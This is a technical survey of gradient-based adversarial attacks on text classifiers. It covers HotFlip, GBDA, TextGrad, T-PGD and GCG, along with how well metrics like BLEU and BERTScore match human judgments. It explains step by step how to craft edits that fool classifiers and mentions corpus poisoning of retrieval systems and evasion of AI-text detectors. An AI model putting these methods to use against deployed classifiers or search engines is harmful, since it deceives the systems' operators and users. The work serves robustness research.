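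The gap between 98% and 2% exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of model, because the character attack could change a tenth of the text, the word attack could change only one or two words, and the tasks were different. Xu and colleagues later ran word-level HotFlip, selecting the replacement that raised the loss most. On film reviews averaging 22 words, one replacement reduced accuracy from 78.8% to 30.1%. On Yelp reviews of up to 50 words, one replacement reduced accuracy by only about 4 percentage points for two LSTM classifiers and 13 for a convolutional one. Xu and colleagues suggest that the Yelp reviews are harder to attack because they contain more words that are plainly positive or negative.

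Word-level classifiers are easy to fool when the attacker can choose almost any word. But these accuracy figures count every changed label as an error, even when the new word reverses the review's meaning. The 41 examples are a better guide to how many attacks still work when the attacker seriously tries to keep the meaning.

### Using gradients to find phrases and writing the edits by hand

Liang and colleagues first used the gradient to choose characters, but later used it only to locate influential phrases, and a person wrote the edits.

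One attack began by finding the 50 characters with the largest derivatives in each training text. Words containing at least three of these characters were labelled "hot", and neighbouring hot words were joined into phrases. To make the model predict a given class, the attacker inserted phrases that occurred most often in that class's texts. For the Building class, the top phrase was "historic", with 7,279 occurrences, followed by "building" and "church". The list also included "is a", so some influential phrases mean little to a reader. The attacker applied the same procedure to the text under attack to find where to edit it.

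Liang and colleagues used three kinds of edit.

Inserting "historic" before "principal stock exchange of Uganda" changed the classifier's output from 99.7% Company to 88.6% Building. When several phrases were needed, they were put in a plausible sentence. For example, adding the claim that a French light aircraft "has appeared in an American romantic movie directed by Cameron Crowe" to the aircraft's entry changed the output from 99.9% Means of Transportation to 90.2% Film.

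The misspelling attack used common misspellings from an existing collection or substituted similar-looking characters, such as the digit 1 for a lower-case "l". "Flim" came from that collection, and the derivatives only confirmed that it pushed the classifier in the right direction.

**Removal.** They deleted only words the sentence could do without. Taking "British" out of "seven-part British television series" lowered the confidence in Film from 95.5% to 60.5% but did not change the label.

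Combining a removal, an insertion and a misspelling could change the predicted class when each edit alone failed to. In an entry about historic roads in Boston, the three edits separately reduced the confidence in Building by 27.3, 17.5 and 10.1 percentage points, respectively. Together they changed the prediction to Means of Transportation, with 95.7% confidence.

These texts are much easier to read than the motorcycle entry, but some of them are no longer true. Liang and colleagues invented the aircraft's film appearance and avoided claims that a reader could disprove online. The example is still valid for a topic classifier, since the entry is about an aircraft. But for a reader who wants to learn about the aircraft, an invented fact is worse than a typing error.

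The method is also slow. Computing the gradients and collecting phrases for 14 classes took 116 hours on a desktop computer, and each finished example took about 15 minutes. Liang and colleagues listed 26 attacks on the character-level classifier, all successful, with an average of 2.5 inserted phrases, 1.0 misspelled phrase and 0.6 removed phrases. These attacks show what a person can do with enough time, but they don't provide a success rate that can be compared with HotFlip's.

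The gradients may not have been essential. Liang and colleagues also replaced each word of a text with spaces, one at a time, and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. About 80% of the influential training phrases found this way matched those found with gradients. Black-box access that reveals confidence scores was therefore nearly as useful for locating phrases as knowing the model's parameters.

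### Replacing words one at a time

In *Adversarial Attack on Sentiment Classification*, Tsai, Yang and Chen (2019) combine noisy embeddings with word-by-word replacement. They first adjust the noise on all the embeddings over repeated gradient steps, and after each step they record the real word nearest to each noisy vector. They stop when the noisy vectors fool the classifier.

Gong and colleagues round every vector to a word, whereas Tsai and colleagues sort the positions by the size of the noise and replace the word with the most noise first. They use the most recently recorded candidate that is not too far from the original word. After each replacement they run the classifier on the actual words, and they stop when the label changes or the attack reaches its limit. The remaining words, whose vectors shifted less, stay unchanged. Testing the actual words also avoids the problem that the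 noisy vectors may fool the classifier when the rounded text does not.

The printed objective can't be exactly the one used. The paper describes it as maximizing the change in the classifier's output while penalizing large amounts of noise, but the formula adds the penalties to the change, and the algorithm minimizes the total. That total is lowest at zero noise, where the algorithm starts. The two penalties also measure the same quantity. This looks like an error in the write-up, since the attack evidently did find replacements.

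On 500 IMDB reviews that a convolutional classifier had labeled correctly, the attack succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 65% for a greedy search. The greedy search went through each review from the beginning, tried up to 20 neighbours of each word and kept any replacement that helped. It often used up its replacements on unimportant words near the start. Its success rate was 65% when it could replace up to 20% of the words, but fell to 18% when the limit was 10%. Swapping two letters in half of the words, without using the model, succeeded only 6% of the time.

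One review advises viewers to enjoy a terrible film as a comedy. Tsai and colleagues' attack made two changes, from "bad acting" to "worse acting" and from "a dozen good laughs!" to "a dozen good laughs yes". The greedy search produced "as long as you leave into this blockbuster telling whether it's horrendous". Tsai and colleagues' version is easy to follow despite its odd ending, but the greedy search's version is hard to follow from the first line.

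### Searching over subword tokens

The same formula works for models that read subword tokens, because these also have one-hot vectors and embeddings. Researchers have also applied it beyond text classification. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it defensively, to choose token replacements in a model's written reasoning that would make another model learn less from copying it. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) uses it to write 50-token passages that a search engine would rank highly for many queries.

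The newer searches generally use the gradient estimate to shortlist replacements, then run the model to choose among them. The search-engine attack chooses a random position, uses the gradient to find the 100 most promising tokens for it, and tries each of them in the model. It repeats this up to 5,000 times. Writing one passage took about four hours. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas cut that to 15 minutes by replacing each batch of queries with its average embedding and processing the work in batches.

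Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, measured how much this second check adds. They attacked GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 language models using a loss that measures how badly the model predicts the text itself. At each randomly chosen position, they shortlisted 50 tokens by gradient and kept the one with the highest true loss. On the smallest GPT-2 model, replacing up to 30% of the tokens raised the loss from 3.92 to 11.03, compared with 8.52 for random tokens in the same positions. The attack also beat random replacement on the five other models.

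When Chan and colleagues reduced the shortlist to a single token, so that the gradient alone chose the replacement, the loss on the smallest GPT-2 model reached only 8.91, barely better than with random replacement. With a shortlist of 100, it reached 11.65. Most of the attack's strength therefore came from trying many tokens and measuring the result. Random replacement was tried only once at each position, so the experiment doesn't show how well 50 random tries would have done.

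Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, examined the estimate more closely while searching for texts that strongly activate particular features inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Among the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest, a better rank hardly made an improvement more likely. The best-ranked tokens did account for a disproportionate share of the total improvement, because a few of them were exceptionally good. The gradient also ranked many helpful tokens poorly, mostly punctuation and formatting. The ranking is noisy, but a shortlist lets the attacker benefit from the few exceptionally good tokens near the top.

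Cardoso and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method descended from HotFlip. It uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, tries a random selection of them and keeps the best. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) used GCG to attack text classifiers made from Pythia and Qwen2.5 language models. They left the original text unchanged and optimized ten extra tokens at the end. On IMDB reviews, the median success rate was almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model, with 7.6 million parameters, and below 20% against the largest, with about 12 billion. On a spam-detection task, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, so size was not a reliable defence.

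Adding tokens at the end makes it easier to keep the correct label, since a reader can ignore them, but it doesn't make the text more natural. Cardoso and colleagues report that GCG usually produces gibberish that mixes languages, scripts, punctuation and pieces of words, because the search doesn't restrict which tokens can appear next to each other.

Subword replacements can create strings that are neither words nor recognizable misspellings. Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, used one-hot gradients and a beam of 50 texts to make English sentences harder to translate. When they allowed pieces of words as replacements, "presented its report" became "banad its report", and a later version of the sentence contained "frontd". Readers can recognize "mooP" as "mood" because most of the word is intact, but nothing in "banad" suggests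 "presented".

In another version of the attack, Kalikman and colleagues allowed only about 10,000 whole words that are single tokens to the model, and they did not change any word that the tokenizer had split. They also added a grammar score to the search. The output was then made of real words, but one customer-service message still read "it was my cable to assist you today". People rated the grammar of these texts 2.9 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for the originals.

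## Can the gradient search itself be made to produce fluent text?

Restricting a search to whole words doesn't guarantee a fluent sentence, because the restriction applies to each word separately. An attack can also include fluency in the loss, so that the gradient steers the search towards edits that both fool the classifier and fit the sentence. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach with its Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA).

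### A matrix of token scores

GBDA works on a matrix of scores, $\Theta$, rather than on the text itself. The matrix has one row for each position in the text and one column for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns each row into probabilities by exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Drawing one token from each row according to these probabilities gives a complete text. The attack adjusts the scores until the texts it draws tend to fool the classifier.

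The search starts close to the original text. At each position, the original token starts with a score of 12 or 15, and every other token starts at 0. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, about the size of BERT's, a score of 12 gives the original token a probability of 84%, and a score of 15 gives it 99%.

Drawing a token is a jump from one option to another, so it has no useful derivative. The Gumbel-softmax replaces the draw with a smooth approximation. For position $i$ and token $j$, it computes the weight

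$$\tilde\pi_{ij} = \frac{\exp((\Theta_{ij} + g_{ij})/T)}{\sum_{v} \exp((\Theta_{iv} + g_{iv})/T)}.$$

The $g$'s are random numbers from the Gumbel distribution. Adding them to the scores and choosing the token with the largest total would select each token with its softmax probability. The formula instead gives every token a weight, and a lower temperature $T$ shifts more of the weight to the token with the largest total. If two tokens have totals of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, but 0.99995 and 0.00005 at 0.1. At low temperatures the weights are almost a one-hot vector, but they still have a derivative with respect to every score.

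The classifier receives the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by $\tilde\pi$. This average generally doesn't correspond to any word. GBDA draws real tokens from the finished matrix, whereas Gong and colleagues rounded noisy embeddings to the nearest word. In the white-box experiments, GBDA draws up to 100 texts and stops at the first one the classifier gets wrong.

### The loss and its two penalties

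The attack minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\tilde\pi, y) + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\text{NLL}(\tilde\pi) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\,(1 - R_{\text{BERT}}(x, \tilde\pi))\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random draws. Guo and colleagues estimate it from ten draws at each of 100 steps.

The first term makes the classifier fail. If $\phi_k$ is the classifier's raw score for label $k$, before conversion to a probability, then

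$$\ell = \max\left(\phi_y - \max_{k \neq y} \phi_k + \kappa,\ 0\right).$$

The adversarial loss falls to zero once a wrong label leads the correct one by $\kappa$, which was set to 3, 5 or 10. From then on, only the two penalties affect the text.

The second term penalizes text that a language model considers unlikely. The model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and the negative log-likelihood is

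$$\text{NLL}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

Perplexity is $\exp(\text{NLL}/n)$, where NLL is the negative log-likelihood of the text and $n$ is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is as hard to predict, on average, as an even choice among 50 tokens. GBDA only replaces tokens, so $n$ stays fixed and lowering the NLL always lowers perplexity. For the blends, the attack averages over the possible tokens according to their weights.

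The third term penalizes lost similarity, measured by BERTScore. A language model computes a vector for each token that depends on the surrounding sentence, so "bank" has different vectors in a sentence about money and one about a river. BERTScore compares each vector $v_i$ from the original text with the vectors $v'_j$ from the altered text and keeps the best match:

$$R_{\text{BERT}} = \sum_i w_i \max_j v_i \cdot v'_j.$$

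The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for rarer words. Guo and colleagues set $\lambda_{\text{lm}}$ to 1 and chose $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ between 20 and 200 using separate data.

### White-box results

Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts per dataset. These are the results for BERT:

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia (encyclopedia topics) | 99.2% | 7.1% | 0.80 |
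| AG News | 95.1% | 2.5% | 0.82 |
| Yelp reviews | 97.3% | 4.7% | 0.92 |
| IMDB reviews | 93.0% | 3.0% | 0.92 |

Similarity here is the cosine between the vectors that the Universal Sentence Encoder, another language model, computes for the original and altered texts. Under attack, GPT-2 and XLM, a multilingual Transformer, did no better than BERT overall. GPT-2's accuracy on AG News fell from 94.8% to 6.6%, and XLM's on IMDB fell from 87.6% to 0.1%.

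The accuracy on AG News corresponds to an attack success rate of about 97%, close to what HotFlip achieved there with misspellings, though GBDA mostly replaces whole tokens with other ordinary ones. Each example took about 20 seconds. A classifier that receives raw text may split it into different tokens from those the attack chose. For example, GBDA might build "juicy" from "jui" and "cy", which the tokenizer would split into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens, and the accuracies above already account for this.

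### What the fluency penalty repairs

To show the fluency penalty's effect, Guo and colleagues attacked GPT-2 with and without it, keeping all other settings the same. One news item reported that the European Commission was about to approve talks on Turkey's entry to the European Union. Before the attack, GPT-2 labelled it World with 99% confidence.

| Original | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
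|---|---|---|
| "a step closer to Brussels" | unchanged | "a step closer to Uber" |
| "The European Commission" | "The eurozone Union" | "Thecom Commission" |
| "accession talks with Turkey" | "accession talks with Barcelona" | "accessrage negotiations with Turkey" |
| World, 99% | Business, 100% | Business, 77% |

The penalty removed "Thecom" and "accessrage", strings that appear when the attack replaces one piece of a word or joins a piece to its neighbour. A language model gives such strings very low probabilities, so they receive a large penalty. "Accession talks with Barcelona" receives a small one because a place name fits there. But Barcelona is a city and can't join the European Union, and Turkey is still the one getting closer in the headline. The version without the penalty names the right country but is much harder to read.

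Both versions are probably still valid, since most people would file a story about joining the European Union under World. The second item is more doubtful. It reported that the number of personal computers would double to about 1.3 billion, and GPT-2 had labelled it Science with 76% confidence. Without the penalty, the altered text included "pensions expected to doublearound about 1.3 billion audits investors", and the label changed to Business. With the penalty, the attack made only two changes, from "PC Market" to "PC Index" and from "personal computers" to "personal consumers". The result is easy to read but is now mainly about consumers and an index. A person might reasonably choose Business too, in which case GPT-2's label isn't a mistake.

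### Choosing where to edit and what to write

In *TEXTGRAD*, Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) object that GBDA needs a lot of memory and computation because it scores every token in the vocabulary at every position. Their attack, TextGrad, considers only a short list of candidates for each position, taken from a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides. They give the model the sentence with nothing hidden, which keeps its suggestions closer to the original words.

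TextGrad uses separate variables for where to edit and what to write. $z_i$ is the probability of editing position $i$, and $u_{ij}$ is the probability of choosing candidate $j$ if that position changes. In each round, the attack draws 20 edited texts using these probabilities and steps along the average of their gradients. The step may produce impossible values, such as a probability above 1, or too many edits, so the attack then moves the variables to the nearest allowed values. This method is called projected gradient descent. The $z$'s can sum to at most a quarter of the number of words, so a 20-word sentence can have no more than five edits. The classifier's input during this search is always real tokens, whereas in GBDA it is blends of tokens.

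Hou and colleagues build fluency into the loss by adding

$$\ell_{\text{reg}} = \sum_i z_i \sum_j u_{ij}\left(\ell_{\text{mlm}}(s_{ij}) - \ell_{\text{mlm}}(x_i)\right),$$

where $\ell_{\text{mlm}}$ measures how badly a word fits its context according to the masked language model, $s_{ij}$ is the candidate and $x_i$ is the original word. Unedited words add nothing, so an attacker doesn't pay for oddities that were already in the text. A candidate that fits better than the original makes the term negative. The search can therefore lower its loss by replacing an unusual word with a more predictable one, even if the unusual word was there for a reason.

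In TextGrad, the part of the loss that measures the attack's success falls to zero once the classifier changes its label, and the search then concentrates on fluency. At the end, TextGrad draws 20 texts and keeps the successful one with the lowest perplexity under GPT-2. If all 20 fail, it starts again from different values, up to ten times.

Hou and colleagues compared several attacks on BERT. HotFlip used the same kind of candidates as TextGrad. SST-2 is a set of short sentences from film reviews.

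| Attack | SST-2: success rate | SST-2: perplexity | AG News: success rate | AG News: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 56.1% | 278 | 49.3% | 398 |
| GBDA | 85.7% | 314 | 70.3% | 457 |
| TextGrad | 93.5% | 266 | 74.5% | 303 |

TextGrad's last step selects texts by their perplexity under GPT-2, which improves its perplexity results because Hou and colleagues measured them with a larger model from the same family. The improvement in success rate is more convincing. Some of it comes from the random draws and restarts, since the success rate on SST-2 fell to 78.3% without them.

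GBDA's 70% success rate on AG News is far below the 97% implied by the original paper. Hou and colleagues set the similarity weight to 200 for this dataset, the top of the original range, because smaller weights gave very poor texts. That may explain much of the difference. If so, GBDA reaches its highest success rates with considerably worse text.

TextGrad also relies on rules outside the loss. It edits only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, excludes very common words and pieces of words, and uses the dictionary database WordNet to remove antonyms. These rules prevent a simple swap of "good" for "bad". Even so, in a small human check, fewer than half of its examples kept their label.

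### Decoding noise with a language model

*Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) returns to adding noise to embeddings but changes how the noisy embeddings become text. Its attack, T-PGD, passes them through several layers of BERT, then turns the resulting vectors back into text with the masked-language-model head, the part of BERT that predicts words. By then each vector includes information about the surrounding words, so the head can take context into account, whereas rounding to the nearest embedding treats every word separately.

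T-PGD also deals with small steps that would disappear in rounding. If $\delta$ is the noise, $g$ the gradient and $\alpha$ the length of a step, the update is

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{Proj}\left(\delta + \alpha \frac{g}{\|g\|}\right),$$

where Proj keeps the noise within a fixed limit. After each step, the attack decodes the text to see whether any words have changed. If the decoded text fails to fool the classifier, the search continues from the noisy vectors and doesn't go back to the embeddings of real words. Small steps can therefore accumulate until a word changes, and the gradient is always computed near the point where the attack uses it.

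T-PGD's noise can affect every word, and edits appear wherever the noise is strong enough to change the decoder's output. The attack has no variables for choosing which words to edit. At the start of each search, it hides one random word and lets the decoder fill it in, which gives the search a different starting point. Hiding a word this way raised the success rate against BERT on SST-2 from 92.2% to 97.0%.

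The decoder can make mistakes even without noise, so Yuan and colleagues add a second part to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta L_{\text{rec}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the classifier's loss and $L_{\text{rec}}$ measures how badly the decoder reconstructs the original text. The attack is designed to raise $L$, so a negative $\beta$ penalizes reconstruction error. When Yuan and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero, the success rate rose only from 97% to 100%, while similarity fell from 0.92 to 0.79 and the average increase in perplexity over the original texts went from 344 to 876.

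The gradient also matters. When Yuan and colleagues replaced it with random noise of the same mean and variance, only 47.5% of attacks succeeded. The gradient helped even though it came from the attacker's own copy of BERT and the attacker could see only the labels from the classifier under attack.

The samples from Yuan and colleagues are not always coherent or grammatical, although they say that the decoder's knowledge of language can guarantee both. "The movie bounces all over the map" became "the movie bounce & all over & map", and a news item about iPod owners downloading a charity single ended up with the words "dar norman can reach the band aid single". Other edits are much better. In a scornful review, "a high school film project" became "a unique school film project", which still reads as an insult because the reviewer thinks the film looks as if someone finished it the day before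 it was due.

### Ordinary sentences with a different meaning

Perplexity does not measure how closely a text matches the original. A language model can give a high probability to a false sentence or to one on a different subject, so a search that minimizes perplexity will accept either.

Kalikman and colleagues give an extreme example in their work on making sentences harder to translate. One version of their method has two phases. The first makes the sentence harder to translate and may use pieces of words. The second repairs the result by minimizing perplexity under a Qwen language model. On average, the finished texts had slightly lower perplexity than the originals. A similarity term in the first phase keeps the candidate texts close to one another, but nothing keeps them close to the original. A sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting its report ended up as "That odd old man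 insulted Marta at the market today." Such a change in meaning is acceptable for a translation test, where the sentences only have to be difficult, but not for an attack on a classifier.

GBDA has a similarity penalty to prevent this, but it can be too weak. Yuan and colleagues tested GBDA and five other attacks, including their own, on three datasets and four classifiers. GBDA had the smallest increase in perplexity in 10 of the 12 comparisons and the lowest similarity to the original in all 12. Against RoBERTa on SST-2, it raised perplexity by only 27, compared with 303 for T-PGD, but its similarity was 0.64, compared with 0.89. Against XLNet, another Transformer, GBDA changed 45% of the words and T-PGD changed 15%. This version of GBDA used only the target's labels, so its figures may be worse than in a white-box attack. They still show that a text can become more fluent by moving away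 from the original. *GradEscape* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on detectors of AI-written text, also found no clear relationship between the amount of editing and automatic readability scores.

Some of GBDA's published successes change the correct answer. In natural language inference, a classifier labels whether a second statement follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, the first statement said that pesticide levels should not exceed official limits where these are available, and the second said that there is "no assigned value" for the maximum concentration in water. The classifier correctly labelled this a contradiction. GBDA changed "no" to "varying", and the label changed to "follows from". The edited statement says that limits exist, so it no longer contradicts the first, and the new label is at least reasonable. Guo and colleagues nevertheless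 present this as a successful attack that preserves most of the meaning.

BERTScore's weights may have contributed to this. They are smaller for common words, so "no" counts for less than "pesticide", although "no" matters more here.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, describe a more general problem with similarity limits. The attacker uses one model to measure similarity while trying to fool another, and the two models can react very differently to the same edit. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari approximate small edits as steps $u$ in a continuous space. A step moves the text by a squared distance of $u^\top B u$ in the similarity model and $u^\top A u$ in the classifier. The attacker's best direction is the one with the largest ratio,

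$$\lambda^* = \max_{u \neq 0} \frac{u^\top A u}{u^\top B u}.$$

If the similarity model allows a distance of $\eta$, the attacker can move the classifier's representation by about $\eta\sqrt{\lambda^*}$. Suppose one kind of edit moves the text by 1 unit in both models, while another moves it by 1 unit in the classifier but only 0.2 in the similarity model. Then $\lambda^*$ is 25, and the attacker can move the classifier's representation by about $5\eta$, five times the similarity limit.

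Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use this to explain how paraphrases with the same meaning can fool a classifier. But if the similarity model barely responds when "no" becomes "varying", the ratio for that edit is also high, and the search will tend to choose it. A high ratio only shows that the two models disagree, and the classifier may be responding to a real change in meaning.

### Choosing from a list of synonyms

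An attacker can also control fluency with a list of permitted words instead of through the gradient. *Breaking BERT* (Subedi, Shah and colleagues, 2025) does this in an attack on a BERT classifier that labels tweets as positive, neutral or negative. The attack uses the gradient to rank the words in negative tweets by importance, then tries synonyms with the same part of speech. After each replacement, the Universal Sentence Encoder similarity must stay above 0.9.

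The attack succeeded on 5,046 tweets, or 64.86% of those the classifier had labelled negative, with an average of two replacements. The classifier's overall accuracy fell from 80.33% to 70.29%. If this refers to the whole dataset of 27,481 tweets, the classifier got only about 2,760 more of them wrong. Part of the gap between 5,046 and 2,760 may come from tweets that it had wrongly labelled negative before the attack. Subedi and colleagues also count an attack as successful if confidence in the negative label falls below 0.5, even if the label doesn't change.

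The published algorithm compares each new text with the previous version, not with the original tweet, so the final text's similarity to the original can fall below the limit. If the score is a cosine, two replacements that each just meet the limit of 0.9 could together reduce the similarity to the original to 0.62.

Synonym lists also don't show which words people usually combine. "Terrible headache" became "atrocious migraine", which is unusual but clear, while "stupid bipolar weather" became "rediculous manic weather", which adds a spelling mistake. In a tweet complaining about a picture, "pretty bad quality" became "awesomely iffy quality". The edit is valid because the tweet still calls the picture probably the worst one posted so far, but hardly anyone would use that phrase.

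## Which automatic scores track what readers see?

Asking people to judge every altered text is slow and expensive, so most papers rely on automatic scores. Some measure how much of the text changed, some estimate whether the meaning changed, and others detect odd or ungrammatical sentences. None measures readability, validity or naturalness directly, so a score is useful only to the extent that it matches human judgments.

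### Counting the changes

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. *TSCheater* (2024), a study of attacks on Tibetan text, uses it alongside measures of meaning and appearance. Edit distance suits misspellings, since a reader can usually recover a word that is one edit away from the original, like "mooP" for "mood". It is a poor guide to meaning, since "good" is closer to "bad" (three edits) than to "great" (four).

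The share of words changed is the number of altered words divided by the number of words in the text. BLEU, a score from machine translation, compares runs of one to four words. For each length, it computes the share of the new text's runs that also occur in the original, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It lowers the score if the new text is shorter than the original. Identical texts score 1, which many papers write as 100.

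*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) illustrates several kinds of bad edit with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" The table gives the three scores for three of these edits, ignoring the question mark.

| Edit | Words changed | Edit distance | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "compare" to "compares" | 12.5% | 1 | 0.59 |
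| "summer's" to "winter's" | 12.5% | 4 | 0.71 |
| "Shall I" to "Am I gonna" | 25% | 10 | 0.61 |

The first edit is a harmless grammatical error, and the second changes the season to its opposite. Both replace one word in eight, so they score the same on the share of words changed. The second edit scores higher on BLEU, but only because "summer's" is near the end of the line, where fewer runs of words include it. The third edit keeps the meaning but no longer sounds like Shakespeare, and it scores worst on both of the simpler measures.

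### Word Mover's Distance and a changed rating

Word Mover's Distance takes some account of which word replaces which. It gives each of a text's $L$ words a weight of $1/L$, places the weights at the words' embeddings, and finds the cheapest way to move them onto the embeddings of the other text. Moving a weight costs its size times the distance. If the only change is that word $b$ replaces word $a$, all the other weights can stay where they are, and the score is

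$$\text{WMD} = \frac{\|e_a - e_b\|}{L}.$$

A replacement with a nearby embedding therefore gets a smaller penalty than an unrelated word, even if it means the opposite of the original, such as "bad" for "good". Dividing by $L$ also makes the penalty for any single edit very small in a long text.

A film review in *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods* shows both problems. The attack changed the reviewer's rating from "4/10" to "7/10", which was enough to change the classifier's label. The edit affected about one word in 370, and its Word Mover's Distance was 0.0089, the lowest of the nine samples that Gong and colleagues printed. In another review, the attack replaced "cliché" with "TahitiNut", at a distance of 0.0317. By this score, changing the reviewer's verdict is less than a third as damaging as substituting a nonsense word. The formula implies that the embeddings of the two ratings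 are about 3.3 units apart, compared with 6.3 for "cliché" and "TahitiNut".

The IMDB dataset labels reviews rated 4 or lower as negative and those rated 7 or higher as positive, so the edit moves the stated rating from the negative range to the positive one. The rest of the review still sounds grumpy, and some readers might call it negative. But the altered text gives a rating of 7 out of 10 that the reviewer never gave, and nothing in it would make a reader suspect the change.

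Gong and colleagues call Word Mover's Distance a valid measure of quality, but they support this only with the samples themselves, without human ratings. They also acknowledge that in their experiments the distance closely follows the share of words changed.

### Comparing whole sentences

Similarity scores like those for GBDA compare a sentence encoder's vector for the original text, $u$, with its vector for the altered text, $v$, by the cosine of the angle between them:

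$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The cosine similarity of two sentence vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The encoder that produces the vectors processes the words together, so it can in principle respond to a "not" more strongly than a word count does. On a standard benchmark of sentence pairs, scores from the Universal Sentence Encoder correlate at 0.78 with human ratings, and those from a BERT model trained for the task correlate at 0.87. But an attacker searches for unusual pairs, and the scores may be much less reliable on those.

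Xu and colleagues compared BLEU and embedding similarity with crowd workers' answers. On short Yelp reviews, HotFlip with a single word replacement scored 92.6 out of 100 on BLEU. TextFooler, a black-box attack that swaps words for synonyms, scored 88.5 at its strongest setting. The workers rated HotFlip's texts as poor paraphrases and TextFooler's as the only good ones. Embedding similarity ranked the two attacks as the workers did, scoring HotFlip 66.5 and TextFooler 84.1. TextFooler had an advantage on this measure because it filters its replacements with the same encoder, but the workers' answers didn't depend on the encoder. Xu and colleagues judged the agreement from charts and did not report a correlation coefficient.

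Deciding whether a particular text has kept its meaning is harder than ranking attacks by their average scores, and it requires a threshold. To find one, Morris and colleagues generated 100 texts at each of five minimum cosine similarities, from 0.95 to 0.99, and asked ten people about each text. On average, people agreed that the meaning was the same only when the minimum was at least 0.98. Applying this minimum, a stricter limit on the similarity of individual word embeddings, and a grammar check reduced TextFooler's success rate against BERT on film reviews from 86.6% to 10.6%.

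The 0.98 limit applies to the BERT-based encoder that Morris and colleagues used, and other encoders may need a different limit. Still, the 0.9 limit that Subedi and colleagues set for their edited tweets looks lenient.

Human ratings also depend on the question asked. Morris and colleagues warn that people asked how "similar" two texts are tend to give high ratings whenever most of the words match, even if the meaning differs. They instead asked whether the changes preserved the original meaning. An automatic score that agrees well with similarity ratings may therefore also reward word overlap.

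Later results are less favourable to automatic similarity scores than those of Xu and colleagues. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) studied texts that an attacker plants in a classifier's training data and found no strong correlation between human annotations and either Universal Sentence Encoder similarity or ParaScore, a score for paraphrases. An attack that barely altered the original texts usually got the highest scores.

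*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) used BLEURT, a learned score of similarity in meaning, and then checked the adversarial texts by hand. Only 11% had kept their meaning, far fewer than the automatic scores suggested. BLEURT splits a long text into sentences and averages their scores. If nine sentences are unchanged and score 1, while the tenth now means the opposite and scores 0.3, the average is still 0.93.

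A correct judgement of similarity doesn't show that the label is still right. *NLP Verification* (2024) includes a dataset of questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. One question, "does that make you a computer or an actual human?", was altered to "does that make it a machine or a person". Both annotators rated the two as very similar in meaning but agreed that the label had changed, since the new question is no longer about the listener.

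### Acceptability and grammar

Xu and colleagues first tried to measure fluency with a BERT model trained to judge whether sentences are linguistically acceptable, but it rated incoherent text from the gradient value method as very acceptable. The model is a text classifier, so it can fail on strange input just like the classifiers under attack.

They then turned to the probability $P(s)$ that the language model XLNet assigns to a sentence $s$, as in perplexity. Longer sentences have lower probabilities, so they used a partial correction for the number of words, $|s|$:

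$$A(s) = \frac{\log P(s)}{\left(\frac{5+|s|}{6}\right)^{0.8}}.$$

The acceptability score is $A$ for the altered text minus $A$ for the original, so a negative score means the text has become less ordinary. For one LSTM classifier of short Yelp reviews, the score was −3.7 for HotFlip and −25.9 for gradient sign noise, and the classifier's accuracy was similar after each attack.

Crowd workers' ratings of naturalness broadly matched the acceptability scores for the three attacks they saw. They did not rate DeepFool's texts, which Xu and colleagues describe as incoherent. In attacks on another LSTM, DeepFool's texts still had an acceptability score of +0.5, slightly better than the originals, but a BLEU score of only 2.9 out of 100. The match between ratings and acceptability scores was therefore found only for the better attacks and may not hold for incoherent text.

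Grammar checkers look for specific faults. LanguageTool, the one most often used in this research, combines thousands of handwritten rules with statistics on unusual word sequences and a language model that detects commonly confused words. Morris and colleagues ran it on the original and altered texts and found more errors in the altered version for 50% of TextFooler's examples. The rule against phrases such as "can't compares" flagged 25 errors in the originals and 328 in the altered texts. Checkers are good at catching this sort of error, but "Gargantuan character interaction", which TextFooler produced from "Great character interaction", breaks no grammar rule.

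Dyrmishi and colleagues report that LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of adversarial texts, whereas people reported errors in 40.6%. They conclude that a checker can't replace human judges. Their conclusion is probably right, but the two figures measure different things. LanguageTool looked for any error in the altered text, while people saw it alongside the original and said whether the edit had introduced errors.

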